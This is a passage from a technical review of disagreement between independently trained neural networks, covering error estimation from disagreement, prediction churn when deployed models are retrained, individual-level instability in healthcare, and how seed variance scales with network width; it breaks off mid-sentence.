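Disagreement did not equal error on ObjectNet. D'Amour and colleagues report that two ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 50.9% of its images, while their error rate was 74.1%. For BiT, disagreement was 25.3% and error was 48.0%. Disagreement underestimated the error by more than 20 percentage points in both cases.

The ratio of disagreement to error changed little between the two datasets, though. For ResNet-50 it was 0.66 on ImageNet and 0.69 on ObjectNet, and for BiT it was 0.46 and 0.53. Dividing each model's ObjectNet disagreement by its ImageNet ratio would have given error estimates of 77% and 55%, much closer to the true values than disagreement alone. Labels for ordinary data can therefore help correct an error estimate for unfamiliar data.

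### Agreement on the line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a more general way to make such a correction. Miller and colleagues had already shown that if one plots many classifiers' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on ordinary data, the points often lie close to a straight line. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of neural networks often follows nearly the same line. Since measuring agreement takes no labels, one can find the line from agreement and use it to predict accuracy:

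1. Measure each network's accuracy on labelled ordinary data, and the agreement of every pair of networks on both ordinary and new data.
2. Convert each rate *p* to *z*(*p*), the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability *p*. This makes the relation closer to a straight line.
3. Fit the line *z*(new agreement) = *a* × *z*(ordinary agreement) + *b*.
4. Put a network's ordinary accuracy into the same formula, and convert the result back to a percentage.

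For CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A network with 90% accuracy on ordinary pictures has a *z* of 1.28, so the formula gives 0.870 × 1.28 − 0.239 = 0.88, which corresponds to 81% accuracy in fog. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 80%.

A refined version also uses each pair's own agreement on the new data. For two networks, it estimates

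average *z*(new accuracy) = *z*(new agreement) + *a* × [average *z*(ordinary accuracy) − *z*(ordinary agreement)]

If agreement equals accuracy on ordinary data, the bracket is zero, and the estimate for two equally accurate networks is their agreement on the new data, as under the GDE. Otherwise the bracket corrects for the gap between agreement and accuracy. With three or more networks, the equations for all pairs together determine an estimate for each network.

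Baek and colleagues tested the method with at least 150 networks for most datasets and 50 for ImageNet-V2. The table compares the average error of the refined estimate with that of using agreement directly as the estimate of accuracy:

| New data | R² of the agreement line | Error of direct estimate (percentage points) | Error of refined estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected pictures) | 0.997 | 5.98 | 1.11 |
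| CIFAR-10.2 (newly collected pictures) | 0.996 | 5.42 | 3.93 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 6.70 | 2.06 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.996 | 3.47 | 1.45 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 8.99 | 1.30 |
| Tissue from other hospitals | 0.226 | 6.79 | 5.47 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 7.35 | 4.95 |

The method worked less well on the tissue and wildlife images, where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line. Users can check the agreement line without labels and so know when to distrust the estimate, which Baek and colleagues see as an advantage.

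On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line fitted almost perfectly, but its slope was 0.839, compared with 0.768 for accuracy. The difference was statistically significant, and the accuracy estimate was off by almost four points. A straight agreement line is therefore good evidence for the method, but it does not guarantee that accuracy follows the same line.

Networks with different architectures followed the same line, and so did copies saved during a single training run, although estimates from a single run were slightly worse. The agreement line seems to match the accuracy line only for neural networks. For other classifiers, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour methods, agreement often formed a line too, but its slope and intercept differed from those of the accuracy line. Baek and colleagues could not explain why neural networks are different. The calibration argument does not cover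 pairs with different architectures, whose agreement need not equal their accuracy even on data like the training data.

### Mistakes that all runs share

The passive sentences in HANS show the main weakness of estimating error from disagreement. The BERT runs averaged 1% accuracy on them, and because there are only two possible answers, two runs could disagree on at most about 2% of the pairs. The estimated error rate would therefore be about 2% at most, when the true rate was 99%.

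The line method cannot detect such a mistake either. If all networks give the same wrong answer on the new data, their agreement, the fitted line and the estimated accuracy are the same as if they had all given the right one. Telling the two cases apart without labels requires an assumption about how the new data relate to the old.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for a network's possible mistakes by training a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the network on ordinary data and disagree with it as often as possible on new data. If the critic disagrees on 3% of ordinary inputs and 33% of new ones, the discrepancy is 30 percentage points.

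A perfect classifier would disagree with the network exactly where the network is wrong, so its discrepancy would be the true increase in error. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large, then apart from sampling error,

error on new data ≤ error on ordinary data + critic's discrepancy

A network with 5% ordinary error would then have at most 35% error on the new data, though its actual error may be well below that.

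A critic can reveal possible mistakes that retraining misses, because it does not have to be biased toward the same solutions as the original training procedure. In principle, it could match a BERT network on MNLI and give the opposite answer on every passive sentence. The bound would then allow for near-total failure on passives, even though 100 ordinary runs had agreed on them. But if the critic cannot represent the right rule, or training fails to find a critic that disagrees enough, the bound can be too low. Checking whether the critic's discrepancy is large enough requires labels for the new data.

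## Changed predictions when deployed models are retrained

Companies retrain deployed models when new data arrive or when engineers change the code. The new version usually replaces the old one if it scores better. Because the two versions come from separate training runs, they also disagree on many inputs for reasons unrelated to the improvement. Engineers call this disagreement "churn".

### Why operators care

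*Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (Shamir and Lin, 2022) describes a user who searches for jobs and finds two attractive results. The user picks one and plans to return to the other, but the same search later gives a different list without the second job. Retraining can cause this even if neither the jobs nor the user's interests have changed.

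Other software may also depend on a model's outputs. According to *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?*, a post on Sift's engineering blog, the company's customers use its fraud scores in their own systems, and most of these uses are sensitive to shifts in the scores. A shop that blocks all orders above a fixed score will block more of them if a new model gives higher scores overall, even if the ranking of the orders stays the same.

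Churn can also mislead engineers. *On the Factory Floor* (2022), which describes Google's model for predicting clicks on search ads, reports that an experimental model can look better in a trial and lose its advantage when engineers retrain it for deployment. The ads a model selects also become part of its later training data, so two versions that start out slightly different can become more different over time.

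### Necessary and unnecessary changes

Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues defined churn in *Launch and Iterate* (2016). Madani and colleagues had already used the same quantity in 2004 to estimate error, but the 2016 group wanted to let a model improve without changing more predictions than necessary.

An update that raises accuracy from 90% to 91% can change anywhere from 1% to 19% of a model's predictions, a share called churn. On 10,000 inputs, the old model gets 9,000 right and the new one gets 9,100 right. Churn is 1% if the new model corrects 100 mistakes and changes nothing else. It reaches 19% if the new model corrects all 1,000 of the old mistakes and makes 900 new ones.

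Suppose instead that churn is 9%, close to the models' error rates. If there are only two classes, every changed answer either corrects a mistake or creates one. The new model must then have corrected 500 mistakes and made 400 new ones. Of these 900 changes, 800 cancel out, so 100 changes would have been enough for the same gain.

With two classes, if accuracy rises by *g* and churn is *c*, a share (*c* + *g*)/2 of the answers change from wrong to right and (*c* − *g*)/2 change from right to wrong. With more than two classes, some changes replace one wrong label with another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

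Prediction changes that aren't needed for an improvement make the improvement harder to confirm. Engineers often run the old and new models on many unlabeled inputs and pay people to label some of those on which the models disagree. According to Cormier and colleagues, the engineers need only 10 labels in the best case, where every difference is an improvement, but almost 1,000 in the worst case, where only 10 of every 19 differences are improvements.

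Even 1,000 labels would confirm the improvement only about half the time. By a standard approximation for two classes, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 10.8 × (*c*/*g*)² labels for a 95% chance of confirming it, where *c* is the churn and *g* is the improvement. Halving the churn therefore cuts the number of labels needed to a quarter. The test needs about 3,900 labels at 19% churn and 880 at 9%.

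A fixed test set may contain too few changed predictions to show whether the retrained model is better. If retraining changes 0.1% of predictions, a test set of 10,000 inputs will include about ten changes, and at least nine must be improvements for the result to be statistically significant.

### Keeping the new model close to the old one

To reduce churn, Cormier and colleagues change the labels on which the new model trains. They code the two classes as −1 and +1. If *y* is the true label of an example and *f*(*x*) is the old model's output for it, the new training target is

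- α*f*(*x*) + (1 − α)*y* if the old model classified the example correctly
- ε*y* if it did not

The constants α and ε lie between 0 and 1. Suppose both are 0.5 and an example belongs to class +1. If the old model output 0.4, which has the correct sign, the target is 0.7. If it wrongly output −0.4, the target is 0.5. The new model therefore learns to imitate the old one where it was right, and elsewhere it is still trained towards the correct class, but with a weaker target than the original label.

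A second version of the method also prepares the first model for later updates. It trains 30 models in sequence, each on a random 80% of the examples with a few input features removed, and anchors each model to the one before. The last of these is the anchor for the first deployed model.

Cormier and colleagues tested both versions on three datasets with ridge regression, random forests and support vector machines, but not with neural networks. Each update added 25% more training examples and three to seven new features. The simple version reduced churn in all nine combinations of dataset and model type, by 14% to 46%, with an average of 25%. The updated model's accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The version with 30 preparatory models reduced churn by 28% on average.

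Despite lower churn, the improvement became harder to confirm in three of the nine combinations. For a random forest trained on Twitter data, the chance that 100 labelled differences would confirm it fell from 42% to 16%, because anchoring reduced the ratio of corrected mistakes to new ones. For a support vector machine trained on the same data, the chance rose from 42% to 87%.

Ridge regression and support vector machines have a single best solution for a given dataset, so their churn came from the new examples and features. Retraining a neural network can cause churn even when the data stay the same.

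### Training two copies to agree

*Large Scale Distributed Neural Network Training Through Online Distillation* (Anil, Pereyra and colleagues, 2018) measured how much a network's predictions change when engineers retrain it without altering anything. The experiment trained a network on Criteo's public advertising dataset of about 43 million examples to predict whether a user would click on an ad.

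Codistillation, a proposed remedy, trains two copies of the model at the same time. They train independently at first, and then each copy's loss gains a term that penalizes differences from the other copy's predictions. After training, the operator deploys one copy and discards the other.

| Model | Loss on validation data | Average difference between two retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.4480 | 0.029 |
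| Average of two separate networks | 0.4461 | 0.022 |
| One of two codistilled networks | 0.4458 | 0.019 |

The last column gives differences between predicted click probabilities. For example, two retrainings of the single network might give the same ad a 20% and a 23% chance of a click. If errors from separate runs are independent, averaging two networks should shrink the difference by a factor of about √2, to 0.0205, close to the observed 0.022. Codistillation reduced the single network's difference by 35% without increasing the computation needed to make predictions. The results varied by about 0.002 over five repetitions, so codistillation's advantage over averaging is uncertain.

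Bhojanapalli and colleagues modified codistillation by using a penalty that treats both copies alike, introducing it gradually, and adding a term that favours confident predictions. On ImageNet, churn fell from 15.2% to 11.1%, and accuracy rose from 76.0% to 76.6%. This took twice as much compute as ordinary training. Training two networks and then distilling them into a third took three times as much and lowered churn only to 12.9%.

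Churn was measured between networks from separately trained pairs, so the result shows more than the agreement that the penalty imposes within a pair. The term that encourages confident predictions lowered churn only to 14.9% by itself, and it raised the calibration error from 0.037 to 0.062. Combined with codistillation, it left the calibration error almost unchanged at 0.039.

### Google's advertising models

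*On the Factory Floor* compares two click models by dividing the difference between their predictions by the average of the two, then taking the mean over examples. If one model predicts a 2.0% chance of a click and another 2.4%, the relative difference is 0.4/2.2, or 18%. Comparing class labels would miss most of the changes that matter, because the predicted probabilities are small and an auction uses them to choose ads.

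Shamir and Lin report relative prediction differences of 20% or more between models with the same configuration and training data. They also found these differences correlate strongly with how much the whole system's behaviour varies, so engineers can detect an unstable model before they deploy it.

For the search-ad model, *On the Factory Floor* gives these results:

| Version | Relative prediction difference |
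|---|---|
| Original | 17% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 12% |
| Ensemble trained with anti-distillation | 10% |
| Single network with a smooth activation function | Under 10% |

Anti-distillation penalizes ensemble members for being too similar, so that each learns something different and their average varies less between retrainings. Forcing members to differ often harms ensembles of large networks, as Abe found for classifiers, but the Google team saw no loss of accuracy. Shamir and Lin explain that other parts of their models made up for any loss.

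Ensembles have a particular disadvantage in advertising. Most of an ad model's weights are in embeddings, which represent each category of an input feature as a list of numbers. An ensemble needs a separate set of embeddings for each member, and looking them up slows training. If the total size is fixed, each member must be smaller, and Google found such ensembles less accurate than one large network.

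The smooth activation function solved this problem for Google. An activation function transforms the values passed from one layer to the next. The common choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Google's replacement, SmeLU, joins the two parts with a curve. Between −β and β, its output is

(*z* + β)²/(4β)

and its slope rises steadily from 0 to 1. Shamir and Lin argue that ReLU's sharp corner gives the loss surface many more irregularities, which makes the final network depend more on the order of the training steps. With SmeLU, Google could deploy a single network instead of an ensemble. Accuracy also rose by 0.1%, about the smallest gain that the team considers significant.

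*Smooth activations and reproducibility in deep networks* (2020) found that smooth activations reduce prediction differences at the same or better accuracy. But *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks* (2021) reports that the benefit shrinks when the training data is shuffled more. Google's ad model trains on each example once, in roughly chronological order, so smooth activations may help it more than they help an image classifier whose data is reshuffled every epoch.

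### Comparing remedies on the same data

The results so far come from different models and different measures. Bahri and Jiang (2021), in *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn*, tested many remedies on the same datasets, running each method five times.

Their own remedy targets training labels that conflict with those of similar examples. It first trains a preliminary network and uses that network's outputs to find the *k* most similar training examples for each example. The labels of these neighbours are then averaged, and the final network trains on the target

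(1 − *a*) × original label + *a* × [*b* × equal probabilities + (1 − *b*) × neighbours' average]

A mislabelled "7" among correctly labelled "1"s will thus have a target that leans towards "1".

They also tried mixup, which trains a network on blends of two random examples and their labels. The table gives results for SVHN, the photographed house numbers:

| Method | Networks trained per deployed model | Accuracy | Churn |
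|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 86.6% | 14.6% |
| Anchoring to one earlier network | 1, plus the earlier one | 87.2% | 12.5% |
| Codistillation | 2 | 87.6% | 12.5% |
| Adaptive label smoothing | 2 | 89.0% | 11.0% |
| Mixup | 1 | 89.1% | 9.6% |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 90.3% | 6.6% |

The ensemble had by far the lowest churn, but it is the only method here that must run five networks for every prediction. Mixup needs no extra networks. It did better than adaptive smoothing on SVHN and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, but worse on the other four tasks.

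The comparison may favour adaptive smoothing, Bahri and Jiang's own method. They chose each method's settings by test accuracy, and a lucky result was more likely for adaptive smoothing because it had 180 combinations of settings, while mixup had only a handful.

Adaptive smoothing can also make a network's probabilities useless as measures of confidence. The best settings for SVHN were *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.9. With these settings, the target for a "7" gives "7" a probability of only 0.19 and every other digit 0.09, even if all its neighbours are also labelled "7". The right digit still has the highest probability, but a network that learned these targets perfectly would assign far too little probability to its answers.

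The ranking also depends on the details of training. Bhojanapalli and colleagues used the same type of network on SVHN and started from almost the same churn, 14.3%. Their codistillation with the confidence term reduced churn to 7.8%, and the older form reduced it to 9.4%, compared with 12.5% for Bahri and Jiang. An operator would have to test the methods on its own system to know which works best.

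### Reducing churn without removing arbitrariness

Anchoring a new model to an old one makes their answers more alike, but it does not make the old answers better justified. Suppose half of training runs would label an ambiguous photograph "wolf" and half "husky". If the first deployed model happens to answer "wolf", its anchored successors will tend to keep that answer. Another company that started with a different seed could keep "husky" just as consistently.

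Shamir and Lin warn that starting from an old model's weights, or distilling from it, can tie later models to a bad solution. Anil and colleagues point out that if models are distilled from earlier ones, reproducing the latest model may require the whole history of its teachers.

Testing whether a remedy reduces dependence on the seed requires repeating the whole process from a different first model. Bahri and Jiang used the same earlier network as the anchor for all five runs, so their 12.5% churn measures disagreement between runs with a common anchor. Runs with different anchors could disagree more.

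An ensemble reduces this dependence directly. As its size grows, its average approaches the average over all possible runs, which doesn't depend on any particular seed. Small ensembles still leave close cases partly to chance, as a calculation for majority votes between two classes shows:

| Split among all possible runs | Two single networks disagree | Two separate votes of five disagree |
|---|---|---|
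| 90:10 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 60:40 | 48% | 43% |

Combining five networks removes most of the disagreement on inputs where nearly all runs favour the same answer. It removes very little when runs are almost evenly split, and the operator could send those inputs to a person instead.

Codistillation and smooth activations also reduced differences between runs without a common anchor, so they do more than preserve one early choice. But they may reduce these differences partly by narrowing the range of functions training can reach, and agreement within that narrower range is not evidence that the data support the answer. Even the predictions of an infinitely large ensemble depend on the network design and training procedure its members share.

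### Updates that break correct answers

Some changes do more harm than others. Replacing one wrong answer with another may not matter to users, but they are likely to notice when a correct answer becomes wrong. The results of Bhojanapalli and colleagues show how often this happens when only the randomness of training changes. Multiplying accuracy by the churn on correctly classified inputs gives the number of correct answers lost:

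| Dataset | Correct answers lost per 1,000 inputs, ordinary training | With codistillation and the confidence term |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84 | 55 |
| SVHN | 51 | 28 |
| ImageNet | 45 | 33 |
| iNaturalist | 58 | 45 |

A retrained network can get inputs wrong that the old one got right. Average accuracy doesn't reveal these new errors, because the new network also corrects about as many of the old one's mistakes. Out of 1,000 images, a retrained ImageNet classifier can get 45 wrong that the old one got right, even if its overall accuracy is unchanged.

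Fine-tuned language models also lose correct answers when they are retrained. When two runs disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one is correct. If either run is equally likely to replace the other, an average of half the disagreements are therefore correct answers that become wrong. For Zhou and colleagues' RoBERTa-large runs, that is 26 per 1,000 questions on BoolQ, 20 on QQP and 16 on QNLI. It is 141 on RTE, where some runs were much worse than others.

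Models with more complex outputs are harder to keep consistent. Amazon Science's *Preventing updated NLP models from backsliding on particular tasks* explains that methods developed for classification did not work well for parsing, which turns a sentence into a tree or graph of its structure. Small differences in local decisions can produce incompatible structures, even when two parsers divide the task the same way. Text generation is similarly difficult because each word depends on the words before it.

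A language model that samples its answers may also appear to lose a correct answer after an update that had no effect. Suppose it answers a question correctly 80% of the time both before and after the update. If an operator samples one answer before the update and one after it, the first will be right and the second wrong in 16% of cases (0.8 × 0.2). The operator can better measure what an update has broken by comparing the share of correct answers in many samples taken before and after it.

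### Decisions about individuals

Average churn can hide large differences between people. If two models disagree on 2% of patients, most patients may get the same decision from every retrained model, while a few get either decision about equally often.

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured this variation for each person. They trained every model 100 times and recorded two quantities. The prediction interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of a person's predicted risks. The decision flip rate is the share of pairs of retrainings that lead to opposite decisions about that person.

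They first used simulated patients, whose true risks were known, and set the decision threshold near 53%. The table covers people with a true risk of 40% to 50%. It compares retraining on a new sample of patients with retraining on the same sample using a new seed:

| Model | Training examples | Interval width, new sample (points) | Interval width, new seed only (points) | Flip rate, new sample | Flip rate, new seed only |
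|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic solver | 500 | 26.0 | 0 | 30.4% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, stochastic training | 500 | 24.0 | 8.3 | 27.5% | 5.9% |
| Network with two hidden layers | 500 | 49.1 | 13.7 | 39.8% | 6.2% |
| Logistic regression, deterministic solver | 5,000 | 8.1 | 0 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, stochastic training | 5,000 | 11.4 | 10.5 | 13.0% | 10.1% |
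| Network with two hidden layers | 5,000 | 15.4 | 9.3 | 15.5% | 6.9% |

With 5,000 examples, all the models were about 74% accurate, so average accuracy did not reveal the differences. When the network was retrained on the same data with a new seed, it still gave opposite decisions about these people in 6.9% of pairs. Decisions never flipped for people with a true risk below 20%.

Miller and Blume conclude that randomness in training can cause about as much variation as replacing all the training data. Their figures support this better for the larger training set. With 5,000 examples, the interval from new seeds was 60% as wide as the one from new samples, but with 500 examples it was only 28% as wide.

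They also attribute much of the instability to flexible models, but the logistic regression results suggest that stochastic training is another cause. Logistic regression has a single best solution, which the deterministic solver found every time. Stochastic training did not converge to it, and with 5,000 examples the logistic regression's decisions flipped more often than the network's. Switching to the deterministic solver would remove this source of arbitrariness with no loss of accuracy.

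The second test used records from a clinical trial of heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days. The networks' predictions again varied more than those of logistic regression, especially for high-risk patients. Because the decision threshold was also about 7%, many of these patients' predictions stayed above it, so the decisions didn't change. The variation could still matter if doctors used the predictions to decide whom to treat first. Miller and Blume cite earlier work in which retraining a deep model on identical data changed its ranking of high-risk patients.

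### Searching all equally accurate models

Retraining with new seeds finds only the models that the training procedure happens to reach. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), Marx and colleagues instead search for conflicting predictions among all models of a given type that are about equally accurate. Miller and Blume define such a set as all models whose test loss is within a small tolerance of the lowest achievable.

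The search can find more disagreement than reseeding because it includes models that ordinary training never produces and allows models that are slightly worse than the best, within a set tolerance. It can also look for the most extreme conflict, while reseeding measures the average difference between typical runs.

Logistic regression with a deterministic solver returns the same model whatever the seed, so retraining with a new seed produces no disagreement. Other logistic models with almost the same accuracy exist, however, and some would classify people near the decision threshold differently.

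Counting everyone whose decision could change under at least one alternative model gives a larger number than comparing two models. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants and 100 alternatives to its current model, and each alternative reverses the decision for a separate group of 100 applicants. Each alternative disagrees with the current model on only 1% of applicants, but together the alternatives reverse the decision for every applicant.

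This broader measure depends on which models the search allows. A flexible enough network could change its answer for one person and keep all its other answers, with almost no effect on accuracy. The search would then find a conflicting model for nearly everyone, including people for whom all ordinary training runs give the same answer. The search identifies decisions that could change while the model still meets the accuracy requirement, whereas reseeding measures how often the actual training procedure changes them.

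### Separating the effect of the seed from the update

When a company updates a deployed model, the data, code and seed usually all change, so comparing the old and new predictions doesn't show which of them changed a particular answer. Retraining the old version with the same data and code but a new seed gives a useful baseline. Google's prediction differences are baselines of this kind because they compare duplicate models, but they don't measure how many predictions a real update changes.

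The share of changed predictions due to the random seed can vary greatly between systems. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, changing only the starting weights produced 88% as much disagreement as changing the starting weights and training on entirely separate data. For Miller and Blume's two-layer network trained on 500 patients, a new seed changed only 16% as many predictions as a new training sample did among people with a true risk of 40% to 50%.

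To estimate the effect of new data, developers can train several networks on the old data and several on the new data, then compare the average predictions of the two groups. Averaging reduces the effect of individual seeds, so the remaining difference mostly reflects the data. Subtracting the baseline from the total churn does not isolate the effect of the data, because it overlaps with the effect of the seed, just as the effects of starting weights and data order overlap. Training a third group on the old data with the new code would show the effect of the code separately.

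## Theory and scaling: whether disagreement shrinks as networks grow

Every comparison so far used networks of a particular size, trained on a particular amount of data. Disagreement may disappear with a large enough network and enough data, or training may leave some answers to chance at any scale. Theorists study this question by working out what happens as a network's width, the number of units per layer, grows without limit.

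Whether disagreement shrinks as networks grow depends on how they scale their output. Suppose that before training, each of *h* hidden units contributes an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, so the sum has variance *h*. Dividing the sum by √*h* gives an output variance of 1 at every width, while dividing by *h* gives a variance of 1/*h*, which approaches 0 as the network grows.

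The scaling also affects what a network learns. A very wide network that divides its output by √*h* can fit the training data by changing each unit only slightly, so its features stay almost as they were at the start. If it divides by *h* instead, its units have to change noticeably, and it learns new features.

### Fixed features

In *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) use the neural tangent kernel to analyse the case of fixed features. This function measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the output on another. At finite width, the kernel depends on the random starting weights and changes during training, but at infinite width it does neither, so all runs learn in exactly the same way.

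The runs still start from different random functions, and training is certain to remove the difference only on the training examples. Suppose there is one training example, with a target of 1, and raising the output there by 1 raises the output on a new input by 0.5:

- Run A starts with an output of 0.2 on the training example and 0.5 on the new input. It has to rise by 0.8 on the training example, so its output on the new input rises by 0.4, to 0.9.
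- Run B starts at −0.2 on the training example and −0.3 on the new input. It has to rise by 1.2, so its output on the new input rises by 0.6, to 0.3.

Both runs fit the training example perfectly but differ by 0.6 on the new input. For squared error, the general formula for the final difference on an input *x* is

*d*(*x*) − Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(*x*) *d*(*x*ᵢ)

where *d* is the difference between the two starting functions, the *x*ᵢ are the training examples, and the weights *w*ᵢ(*x*) depend only on the kernel. In the example, this is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. More units would not reduce the difference, but more training examples similar to *x* would.

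Subtracting the starting function from the network's output throughout training removes this source of randomness, because every run then begins with an output of zero. Geiger and colleagues tried this and their results did not change qualitatively. They also considered the leftover randomness negligible in their experiments because the training set was large. Fixed-feature theory therefore allows disagreement to persist at infinite width, but these experiments do not suggest that the starting function is a major cause of it.

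### Learned features

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, studied networks that divide by *h*. These networks use the maximal update parameterization, which also adjusts other settings so that networks of every width learn features at a similar rate.

In this case, theory predicts that the units in a very wide layer behave like independent draws from one distribution, which is the same for every seed. Two runs draw different units, but the average over so many units is practically the same, much as two large opinion polls agree without asking the same people. The two networks then compute the same function even though their weights differ.

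This limit removes the influence of the starting weights, but not necessarily that of the data order. Vyas and colleagues found that early in training, networks of different widths showed the same small rises and falls in loss from one batch to the next. An infinitely wide network might therefore learn a different function if it saw the batches in a different order. Summers and Dinneen found that at ordinary widths, changing only the data order caused as much disagreement as changing every source of randomness.

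### How seed variance falls with width

Geiger and colleagues trained fully connected networks to distinguish even from odd MNIST digits. They used 10,000 training images, each reduced to ten numbers, and 20 runs for each network size. For networks large enough to fit the training data, theory predicts that the variance in output between runs is inversely proportional to width. A run's typical deviation from the average output is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of width. Because the number of weights grows with the square of the width, this deviation is also inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of weights. The measured variance fell roughly as predicted.

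A deviation in the output shifts the boundary between the two classes, and the inputs between the old and new boundaries change label. The disagreement rate should therefore shrink in proportion to the shift. Geiger and colleagues argue that the extra error caused by the seed shrinks faster, with the square of the shift, because near a good boundary almost as many changes correct a mistake as create one. Quadrupling the width should then halve the disagreement rate but cut the extra error to a quarter. They measured the extra error, which fell somewhat more slowly than predicted, with an exponent of −0.42 in the number of weights instead of −0.5.

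Variance between runs does not always fall as a network gets larger. In these experiments, it peaked at the size where the network could only just fit all the training labels, and it fell only beyond that point. The networks had no weight decay or anything else to limit the size of their outputs, which grew very large near the peak.

Vyas and colleagues worked at a more realistic scale and mostly trained on data that the network saw only once. They compared networks by their logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities, and used the widest network as a stand-in for an infinitely wide one. Narrower networks came steadily closer to it as their width increased. The width needed for nearly the same behaviour depended on the task:

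| Data | Training | Approximate width needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (five million small images) | One pass | 128 |
| ImageNet | Four passes with heavy augmentation | 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (text) | One pass | 4,000 |

Developers use networks of these widths in practice, and the language model GPT-3 has a width of 12,288. Vyas and colleagues also report that the variance due to starting weights falls in inverse proportion to width. They do not convert the logits into a disagreement rate.

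The networks departed from the limit in several ways:

- Long training: on ImageNet and text, narrow networks gradually fell behind wider ones, and the width needed to match the limit increased with training time.
- Repeated data: when Vyas and colleagues trained for many passes on 200,000 images, networks of different widths still differed on the training set at the largest widths tested. On test images, the differences nearly vanished.
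- Wrong labels: when half of the labels in a set of 50,000 images were wrong, the variance between seeds was much larger and networks of different widths differed significantly.

These departures help explain why the CIFAR-10 networks in earlier experiments disagreed so much. Researchers had trained them for dozens or hundreds of passes over 50,000 images, rather than a single pass.

The same difference in data may explain an apparent conflict about ensembles. On CIFAR-10, Geiger and colleagues averaged 20 small convolutional networks that were each 67–72% accurate. The ensemble was about 80.6% accurate, compared with 77.5% for the widest single networks. They recommend averaging several medium-sized networks instead of training one very large one. Vyas and colleagues found that with fresh data, a single wide network outperformed an ensemble of narrow ones, because the narrow networks shared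 a weakness that averaging could not remove. With repeated data and many wrong labels, however, they found that some ensembles of narrower networks outperformed ensembles of wider ones.

Vyas and colleagues caution that their limit holds training time fixed while width grows. Developers usually train larger models for longer, which moves the network away from the limit even though the added width moves it closer. The experiments do not show which effect is larger.

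### A bound on disagreement from the benefit of doubling the size

*Model Agreement via Anchoring* proves that two networks must make similar predictions if both are close to the best possible for their size. The theorem covers networks that predict numbers, and disagreement *D* is the average squared difference between their predictions.

The proof starts from the two-network case of the ambiguity decomposition. If *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the expected squared errors of the two networks and *L̄* is that of their average, then

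*D* = 2(*L*₁ + *L*₂) − 4*L̄*

Let *R*(*n*) be the lowest expected error that any network with at most *n* hidden ReLU units can approach, however its units are connected. Suppose two networks of this size each have an error of at most *R*(*n*) + ε. The argument then takes three steps:

1. Placing the two networks side by side and averaging their outputs gives a single network with at most 2*n* hidden units.
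2. The error of this combined network cannot be lower than *R*(2*n*), so *L̄* ≥ *R*(2*n*).
3. Inserting the limits on *L*₁, *L*₂ and *L̄* into the identity gives the theorem:

*D* ≤ 4(*R*(*n*) − *R*(2*n*) + ε)

Disagreement, *D*, is therefore at most four times the sum of the reduction in the best error from doubling the size and the amount by which each network's error may exceed the best for its size. If the best error is 0.100 at size *n* and 0.098 at size 2*n*, and both networks are within 0.001 of the best, *D* is at most 4 × 0.003 = 0.012. Predictions could still typically differ by 0.11, which for targets between 0 and 1 is enough to change many decisions near a threshold of 0.5. A small *D* therefore does not guarantee that the networks will rarely disagree on labels.

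The identity needs no assumption about training, so it also applies to ordinary networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers had a Brier score of 0.317 individually and 0.294 when averaged in pairs. The average squared distance between two networks' probabilities was therefore 4 × 0.023, or 0.092. An averaged pair is itself a network of twice the size, so a network of that size could improve the score by at least 0.023. By the same reasoning, whenever two equally good networks disagree, there is a better network at most twice their size.

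How quickly the bound shrinks depends on the learning curve. If targets lie between 0 and 1, the error can fall by 0.01 at most 100 times, so within 100 doublings of network size, at least one must lower the error by no more than 0.01. But 100 doublings multiply the size by about 10³⁰, so this guarantee has no practical value. Real learning curves often follow a power law, in which the avoidable error falls as *n*^(−γ), where *n* is network size. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* cites typical values of γ between 0.05 and 0.5 for large networks. Halving the part of the bound that depends on size then requires a network four times as large if γ is 0.5, but about a million times as large if γ is 0.05.

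The theorem's main limitation is that it assumes training produces networks that are nearly optimal on the whole population of inputs, among all possible ways of connecting *n* units. Finding such networks would take a search over architectures with almost unlimited data. Ordinary training fits one fixed architecture to a limited dataset, which does not guarantee a small ε. The constant 4 may also be larger than necessary for neural networks. The paper proves that it cannot be lower for stacking, which combines several models using linear regression, but gives no such proof for networks.

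### Fewer errors or shared errors

The theorem implies that if doubling the networks' size would hardly reduce their error, two near-optimal networks must make similar predictions, even if both are often wrong. Infinitely wide networks that learn features compute exactly the same function, and so make the same mistakes, if they see the same batches in the same order.

Disagreement can therefore fall because networks make fewer errors or because they share more of the errors that remain. The disagreement-to-error ratio separates the two. The table starts from two networks that each mislabel 20% of inputs on a two-class task and disagree on 20%. Chance-adjusted agreement is Goel and colleagues' measure, computed from labels:

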